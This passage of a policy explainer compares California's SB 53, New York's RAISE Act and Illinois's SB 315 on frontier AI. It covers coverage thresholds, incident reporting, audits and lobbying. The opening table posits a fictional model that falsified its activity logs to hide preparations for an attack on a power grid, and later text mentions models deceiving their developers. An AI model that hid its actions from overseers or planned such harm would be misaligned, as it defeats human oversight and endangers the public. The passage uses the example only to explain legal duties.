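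| August 10 | Engineers discover that the model falsified its activity logs to hide preparations for an attack on a power grid | An incident report, by August 25 | Office of Emergency Services |
| August 12, 3 p.m. | They discover that the attack could cut power to hospitals within days | A warning, by 3 p.m. on August 13 | The police or another suitable authority |
| January 1, 2027 | The framework is a year old | A completed review, with an update if appropriate | The public, if Larkspur makes a material change |

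The statute does not set a starting point for the three months, so the April date is based on the assumption that Larkspur counts from the day the law took effect.

Even after warning the police, a developer would still have to file a report with the state within 15 days, according to the September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Larkspur can amend that report later as its engineers learn more. Both deadlines run from discovery, so the company would not miss one merely because its engineers overlooked the falsified logs for months. If Larkspur had instead discovered on August 10 that a thief had copied the model's weights, and nobody had been hurt, it would not have had to file an incident report with the state.

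### Penalties and public computing

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a false statement that the law prohibits. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is hard to predict.

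SB 53 requires both large and smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that would give academics and startups computing power for AI research. A consortium of 14 academics, labor representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would design it, preferably for the University of California, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. These provisions don't take effect until legislators appropriate money. The Senate floor analysis estimates that planning alone would cost $2.5 million. It also estimates the Department of Justice's costs at about $2 million a year, but that estimate was based on the attorney general receiving the incident reports, which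 is no longer the case.

### How the drafts changed

The bill became stricter at first. In its analysis for the July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments and recorded that Wiener had agreed to them. The most important would require a yearly outside audit of whether a developer was following its safety protocol, starting in 2030. The committee cited the expert report and New York's RAISE Act, which required audits at the time, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 because of doubts that there were enough qualified auditors.

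The same amendments lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50. In its explanation of the amendments, the committee did not give a reason for the lower number or name anyone who asked for it. Wiener told legislators, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, that he had worked out a $100 million revenue threshold with the committee to avoid covering startups. The committee also proposed the 24-hour warning, after asking whether the attorney general was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. Penalties would have ranged from $10,000 for minor violations to $10 million for repeatedly and knowingly putting lives at risk.

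The bill still required audits when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered it on August 20. By September 5, that requirement was gone and the maximum penalty had fallen to $1 million. The Assembly privacy committee's September analysis lists 13 ways the bill had been narrowed, all "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify which opponents requested which changes.

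Many of these changes likely came from requests that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups made in a letter, which the July analysis reprints.

| Request in the July letter | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| Define catastrophic risk more narrowly than "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Adopted: single incidents only |
| Exclude publicly available information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Adopted |
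| Accept existing model cards, with only high-level summaries of evaluations | Adopted |
| Limit the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Adopted: the Department of Technology makes recommendations and legislators decide |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly adopted, through the good-faith exemption |
| Allow at least 60 days to correct a violation | Rejected; a 30-day period for minor first violations also disappeared |
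| Cover models according to risk, not the developer's size | Rejected; the revenue threshold rose to $500 million |

Several of the matches are close enough to make it likely that the letter caused the changes, though they do not prove it. The removal of the audit requirement is harder to explain. The letter addressed the July 8 text, which had no such requirement, and the committee's September analysis does not identify anyone who asked for the removal. Commenters on the draft expert report had called the auditing field immature, but the delay until 2030 was meant to deal with that.

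The amendments of September 5 moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services. The committee's analysis does not identify who proposed that change either, though the committee's doubts in July about the attorney general's role in an emergency may have contributed. In a September letter, the trade groups called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that the office would need to protect them from criminals and foreign adversaries. But the amendments had also made those summaries confidential, whereas the July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use.

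Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, any case of a model deceiving the developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Larkspur's stolen weights would have been reportable within 15 days. Apart from the loss of the audits, this was probably the most important change, because developers no longer had to report most of the events that could have warned the state before anybody was harmed.

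The Assembly passed the final text on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the bill as a blueprint for other states when he signed it on September 29.

### What the law leaves out

The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which is fair because SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. Developers only have to explain, in the Assembly committee's words, "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A framework that covered all ten subjects but promised very little might well satisfy the law, and because developers must comply with their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer one that promises little. But anyone can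 read a company's framework and compare it with others, which makes a weak one embarrassing.

The law also gives the state no power to block a release. Unlike under SB 1047, a developer that finds an unreasonable risk of catastrophe can still release the model, as long as its framework permits this and its transparency report summarizes the finding. If the framework forbids the release, the attorney general can seek a penalty for the breach. The July amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law omits this requirement.

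SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm, so a person injured by a model gains no new right to sue. Existing law still applies to such cases. Developers can be penalized under SB 53 only for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking their commitments. The legislature acknowledges in its opening findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but SB 53 imposes no duty of care.

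Without audits, it is also harder to check whether developers keep their promises. The attorney general can compare a company's public framework with its public transparency reports, but would probably need an investigation or a tip from an employee to learn whether the company ran the tests as described.

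## How do the New York and Illinois laws differ from California's?

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53. New York added a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a state office that can write further rules. Illinois adopted the shorter deadline too and became the first state to require a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after the rewrite

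New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, when SB 53 still dealt mainly with whistleblowers. That version of the act was closer to SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

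Accounts differ on whether this version also required outside audits. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an annual independent audit whose report the developer had to publish in redacted form and send to the state's homeland security division. California's Assembly privacy committee also cited a New York audit requirement in July 2025. But CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, wrote that "some legislators" thought the act should mandate audits, which suggests that the bill no longer did. The final act does not require audits.

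New York's RAISE Act was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature when Newsom signed SB 53 in September (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). This gave Hochul a milder law to use as a template, and she signed the RAISE Act on December 19 on condition that legislators rewrite it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*).

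Her complaint is partly justified for a ban on risky releases, since a developer would have to guess where a court would draw the line. But SB 53 is hardly more specific, because it lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. Its vagueness matters less mainly because it requires less of developers.

New Yorkers call this kind of agreed rewrite a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026, the day before their session opened, and it replaced much of the act with California's text. Hochul signed it on March 27. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article the 2025 bill created and replaces it with a new one. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

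Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York also copied California's non-binding statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

John Bailey of AEI defends mandated transparency by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is less persuasive against the release ban that New York dropped, because a general standard of acceptable risk can stay the same while the technology and the tests change.

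### What New York added

Developers must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* calls New York's deadline "materially more aggressive". A developer that has already told New York has little reason to wait another 12 days before telling California, so the shorter deadline may become the usual one.

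The larger difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office receives the incident reports and can approve federal rules as a substitute for the state's reporting requirements. According to Davis Polk, the office will enforce some of the act's provisions against large developers, and the attorney general will enforce others. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the June 2025 bill.

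The office can also write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists this among the office's powers under the final act, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking authority as broad. In California, even a new definition of who is covered needs the legislature's approval. New York's law could therefore become more demanding than California's without another legislative vote, although the office cannot exceed its powers under the statute. Rules could also add some of the specifics that Hochul found missing.

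### Illinois and SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar except for the Illinois audit. The enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports that reading, since it lists the same ten subjects for a safety framework and the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's SB 53.

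Illinois also uses a 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers is the same as California's. The shorter deadline will probably produce few early warnings, because Illinois kept California's narrow definition of an incident.

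From 2027, Illinois also requires large developers to register with its emergency management agency, name their main owners and share the cost of administering the act. New York has a similar filing rule. A company that fails to file in Illinois can owe $1,000 a day. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

Most of the Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. The delay makes little difference to frameworks, since California already requires the same companies to publish one. With the delay, developers and auditors have 18 months from the day Pritzker signed the bill to prepare for audits.

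### How the Illinois audit works

Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. It also chooses the auditor, and the act does not require the state to license or approve the auditor.

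The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the act on frameworks and disclosure. That part requires the developer to have a framework on all ten subjects, follow it, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no false statements about any of this. The required audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in separate sections of the act.

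The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework and does not have to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from the previous section, promises in its framework to have outside experts test every model twice before release, then skips the second test. California's attorney general might never find out. An Illinois auditor with access to the testing records should notice, and would have to report the omission if it was material. But if Larkspur had promised only to "consider" outside testing, it could skip both tests and still pass the audit.

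The developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can protect trade secrets, confidential business information or security by making the auditor read material on its premises, forbidding copying and restricting notes. These limits are sensible for documents that might help someone steal a model's weights, but they could also make it hard for the auditor to check its conclusions later. The act does not name anyone to settle disputes over access.

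After the audit, the auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend any improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. It must also describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

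Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

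A bad audit finding carries no automatic penalty and doesn't force the developer to withdraw a model or accept the auditor's recommendations. The Illinois attorney general can sue over the violation that the auditor found, such as a broken commitment in the developer's framework, with the same maximum penalties as in New York. Skipping the audit is a separate violation. An audit may matter most as evidence. If a developer uses one framework for all three states, a published report that it broke a commitment would also help the attorneys general of California and New York.

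### The dispute over audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. Many safety advocates had wanted that shift since California dropped its own audit requirement. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted the California expert report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The group's point is strong, because California's attorney general can check little from published documents.

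CCIA answers that mandatory audits create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". It notes that the European Union's code of practice lets developers choose internal assessments over external ones. This shows that other regulators require less, but not that audits fail. CCIA's objection on safety is harder to dismiss, because a compliance audit improves safety only if the framework contains useful commitments and the developer would otherwise have broken some of them.

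It is also unclear whether enough qualified auditors exist. California's Assembly committee proposed waiting until 2030 because it doubted this, and Illinois has allowed two years less. The Illinois act lets an auditing firm contract with technical experts, which should help. But many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or recently did, and hiring them may make an auditor less independent.

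Other states have started to address auditors' qualifications. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California enacted two measures in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for outside auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits. California is thus building a system for approving auditors, which Illinois lacks, but unlike Illinois it does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Virginia ordered a study of whether to license AI auditors.

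The Transparency Coalition, which contributed to the Illinois bill's wording, compares AI audits to financial ones. It argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on a client's books, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving those of the energy company Enron. The example also shows the weakness of relying on reputation, since Enron paid Arthur Andersen and the auditor's collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors. A penalty that comes after the damage is even less reassuring when the risks are catastrophic.

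Under the Illinois act, too, the company being audited pays the auditor. The act bars fees that depend on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to please a client, but an auditor that wants the next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the act does not limit how many years a developer can use the same firm. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest too much on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies choose, and proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. Illinois could have moved in this direction fairly easily by paying auditors from the fees it already charges large developers to cover the cost of administering the act.

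The remaining problem is that auditors have no clear standard to apply. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but that phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing detailed rules. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the federal standards body NIST published in 2023. Without common rules, two auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions about whether it had "substantially complied".

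Testing the models themselves would be even harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Illinois avoids much of this difficulty by having auditors check whether a company kept its commitments. This makes the audit more feasible, but a clean report will reveal little about how dangerous a model is.

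In June 2026, before Pritzker signed SB 315, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 315, into federal law and then override the states. This weakens the claim that frontier developers could not accept the Illinois model. It does not show that OpenAI would welcome a state audit, because the company was asking for preemption in return.

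Illinois has also tried to protect its audit requirement from a weaker federal rule. A developer may comply with a federal standard instead of the Illinois one, but only if the federal standard includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A federal law that expressly overrode this condition would still take precedence.

### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
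|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; rewrite signed March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework for large developers | Publish it and follow it | Same as California | Same as California |
| Transparency report | By the day of a model's release | Same as California | Same, with large developers' risk summaries in machine-readable form |
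| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, with a redacted report published |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general; the emergency management agency can fine companies that fail to register |
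| Maximum penalty for main violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Bills in other states

In 2025, Michigan state representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced House Bill 4668, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act. The bill would have required outside audits before Illinois did. CSIS, which tracked the Michigan bill and one in Massachusetts until June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had made little progress. A frontier bill in Utah did not become law either.

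R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, published in March 2026, warned that misguided AI mandates were spreading from state to state, and cited New York's imitation of California as an example. Illinois followed four months later, but AEI's comparison, published in October, still listed frontier laws in only those three states.

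## Which models and companies do the laws cover?

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests to decide who must comply. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators wanted to single out a few rich companies and their most capable models. The tests seem to cover the companies, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the compute threshold.

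### How the two tests work

The final RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A system that only predicts protein shapes is exempt, however much computing was used to train it. A company that intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold becomes a frontier developer when it begins training.

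The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not only its sales of AI. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a conglomerate counts as large. The conglomerate's revenue is not counted for a startup in which it holds a minority stake without control. New York also exempts in-state universities that do academic research on AI.

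A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold has only the basic duties, such as incident reporting, while one that also exceeds the revenue threshold has the full set of duties. According to the Carnegie Endowment, California combined the two thresholds to spare smaller companies and less capable systems.

According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), California's expert group had said training compute might be the "most attractive option" but warned that thresholds based on a developer's own characteristics, such as its headcount, "may inadvertently ignore key players". That warning also applies to revenue. Using revenue does less harm here than it would as the only test, because developers with little revenue still have the basic duties. However, the state cannot fine them for neglecting those duties.

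### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters (mostly weights) on every token, the formula is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. Taha Research Platform's *Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives the same approximation in its account of a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes out just above the threshold:

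6 × 10^12 × 1.7×10^13 = 1.02×10^26

With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6×10^25, just below it.

Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process each token, and only those count in the formula. If an eighth of the trillion parameters were active, training on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.3×10^25 operations, far below the threshold. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to whether the laws cover it.

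The count also includes computation after the first stage of training. SB 53's definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success. If the developer of the 16-trillion-token model used another 5×10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.01×10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving more of its training to the later stages.

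The rule is less clear when one company modifies another's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computing itself.

The definition also does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. It counts the computing used to train the smaller model, but apparently not the computing used to train the larger one.

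### Training cost and revenue

SB 1047 paired the same compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, and MultiState reports that New York's 2025 bill did too. A cost test becomes easier to avoid as computing gets cheaper. For example, at $1 per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as many operations without exceeding the limit. Falling prices don't affect whether SB 53 covers a model.

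The two approaches can give opposite results, as these invented cases show.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A startup with $5 billion from investors and no revenue trains a model with 2×10^26 operations for $150 million | Full duties | Basic duties, no civil penalties |
| A retailer with $50 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations for $80 million | No duties as a developer | Full duties |
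| A startup spends $20 million and 4×10^25 operations fine-tuning another company's frontier model | Full duties for the new model | Probably none |
| An AI company with $2 billion in revenue has never used more than 8×10^25 operations on a model | No duties as a developer | None |

The revenue test protects startups more reliably than SB 1047's cost test would have, which addresses much of the 2024 complaint that frontier laws would hurt them. But it also protects a startup that has raised $5 billion, which can afford a safety team and may have a more dangerous model than a startup with ten employees. The higher revenue threshold was one of the concessions to SB 53's opponents, and the California State Assembly (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold as another.

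### The Claude models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many "used considerably less" and notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore stay below the threshold even under SB 53's broad counting rule.

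"Most" allows for some larger models. A commenter on the same post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 operations and that several versions of Claude Opus did not. The commenter is an outsider, and had earlier put some of the Opus models at 3×10^26.

Nearly all the duties in the three laws concern frontier models, so a developer has very few duties for a model trained with, say, 8×10^25 operations. It does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It can also leave the model out of its safety framework and its summaries of risks from internal use. Even if someone used the model to kill a hundred people, the developer would not have to report a critical safety incident, because all four kinds of incident involve a frontier model. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to the model either.

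The company itself is still covered if it has trained any frontier model, and a large developer must still follow its framework. If the developer promises in its framework to test every model, the attorney general might be able to sue it for failing to test a smaller one. A court could disagree, since SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models.

Distillation widens this gap. A developer could train one very large model, use it only in-house, and sell smaller models distilled from it. California would receive confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from that internal use. The public would see the developer's framework, but the developer would not have to publish a transparency report on any model the public could use.

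Because of this gap, documentation is probably still voluntary for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Its smaller models do not necessarily go undocumented, since Anthropic published system cards before any state required them.

### Why count compute at all?

Using training compute to decide which models the law covers has practical advantages. Developers have to plan and pay for compute before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. Their engineers can calculate the total from company records without having to agree on what makes a model dangerous. Few small companies can afford 10^26 operations, so most don't need legal advice on whether they are covered.

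Compute also has some connection to risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that many of the new capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. But they recommend that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures, which now looks better than relying on a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

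The connection between training compute and capability weakens as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests into one capability scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 1.7×10^25 in a year and 2.8×10^24 in two. The yearly rate is uncertain, but even a much slower one would let developers train models with dangerous capabilities using less compute than a fixed threshold within a few years.

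Before Kaplan's disclosure, forecasters worried more that a fixed compute threshold would cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, warned that the number covered would keep growing unless regulators raised the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so such forecasts may be too high as well.

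The laws can cover mediocre models that were expensive to train while missing excellent ones that were cheap to train. Raising the threshold would miss more of the excellent models, and lowering it would cover more of the mediocre ones.

### Other ways to draw the line

Capability tests would measure the danger more directly. A law could cover any model that can, for example, break into a well-defended network without help. But a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model. The developer would also usually run the tests itself, so if it suspected a bad result, it would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

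OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects gains in efficiency. Kaplan points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss alone would therefore miss some of the abilities legislators care about most.

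Legislators could instead look at what a company spends each year on AI research and computing. This test would cover a well-funded startup with no revenue, and a company could not avoid it by training its best model more cheaply. It fits Kaplan's view that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual training runs need less of it than outsiders thought. But companies and the state would have to agree on which spending counts, and the test might needlessly cover a large company that spends heavily on harmless AI products.

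The European Union leaves more to a regulator's judgment. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate smaller models based on other criteria, including capabilities and number of users. A Claude model trained with 8×10^25 operations would exceed the European threshold but not the American ones. Designation lets the regulator respond to new training methods, but companies are less certain which models the law will cover, and the regulator needs enough expertise to choose well.

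The states would probably do best to keep the compute test for identifying companies, but apply the duties to every model from those companies that performs about as well as their frontier models. That would cover most of the models Kaplan described without adding any startups. It would still miss a company that never crossed 10^26 operations, so the states would also need a power of designation like Europe's.

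California may extend its rules to far more companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include the small companies that SB 53 was written to spare.

### Who can change the thresholds

In California, only the legislature can change which models and companies the law covers, but the Department of Technology must send it recommendations each year, the first by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider federal and international thresholds, whether a developer can tell early and easily that it is covered, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold helps developers tell early and easily, but it doesn't help outsiders check, at least while companies keep their compute figures private.

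California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Some supporters of light regulation also want the definitions to change. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's limited reach but says its value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

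Starting in 2028, New York's new office must include any changes it recommends to the law in a yearly report. Its power to write rules probably does not let it change a number in the statute. If California changes its threshold, the thresholds in New York and Illinois will not change automatically, and the three states' laws could begin to cover different companies.

### Which companies are covered, and how anyone can tell

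OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the companies most often considered large frontier developers. Outsiders can establish a company's revenue, or that of its affiliates, much more easily than whether it has ever used more than 10^26 operations on a model, especially when the company is publicly traded and has to publish accounts.

SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose a model's training compute, even in a transparency report, though compute is the one figure that determines whether the developer had to publish the report. A published safety framework is some evidence that a company considers itself covered, but companies also published such documents before the law existed. A company that decides it is not covered does not have to explain why.

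New York will make the large developers easier to identify. From January 2027 they must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years, and the state's new office must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will depend on self-reporting, though a large developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The list will not show which of a company's models passed the compute test, or name the frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

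## What have companies and advocacy groups done to shape the bills?

Companies and advocacy groups have shaped the frontier AI laws mainly by negotiating their wording. In 2026 both sides also spent heavily on elections, and the industry's spending was much more successful in races for California's legislature than in races for Congress.

### The organized groups

In California, a bill's sponsors usually help draft it and gather support. Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, also sponsored SB 53. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mostly on incomes and corporate power, sponsored SB 53 too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of SB 1047, is the campaign arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the tracker that graded companies on their Seoul promises, publicizes cases in which it thinks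 AI companies have broken their word.

Some of these small organizations have found larger allies. In *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson lists the Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, among SB 53's supporters.

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, opposed SB 53 together with the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber of Progress, a left-of-center trade group founded by the former Google executive Adam Kovacevich, also represents the industry. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, fought SB 1047.

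Google and Microsoft said much less in public about SB 53 than OpenAI or Anthropic did. They were not necessarily neutral, since a company can let a trade association argue for it instead of signing a letter itself.

### What the companies said

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, a year after its lukewarm letter on SB 1047. The company said it would prefer federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It endorsed the bill three days after amendments settled the final text, which no longer included the audit requirement. This milder version mostly required things the company was already doing.

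In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork. It would also have let a developer satisfy California by signing a federal agreement that it had negotiated itself and that California could not enforce. Legislators accepted the idea only for incident reports.

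Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Johnson lists the company as an opponent, alongside the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. The letter is consistent with either account, because a bill with such a broad exemption would have required very little of OpenAI.

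Companies became more supportive once the laws were settled. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for a federal law. They were endorsing the rewrite she had negotiated, which was milder than the bill legislators had passed in June. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

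In the spring of 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill to protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a developer that had published the reports would not have been liable for harm caused by carelessness, which SB 1047 would have penalized.

Legislators passed SB 315 instead, which OpenAI's June blueprint offered to accept as federal law in exchange for preemption.

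### Drafting and lobbying

The trade groups' letter of July 2025 is the clearest example of successful lobbying on SB 53, but it does not explain why the audit requirement disappeared. Newsom's office may have been involved, as Encode told the news outlet CalMatters that the office helped shape the final amendments. Newsom had vetoed Senator Wiener's previous bill, so his staff could ask for major changes to this one. Companies with access to Newsom did not need to persuade legislators one by one.

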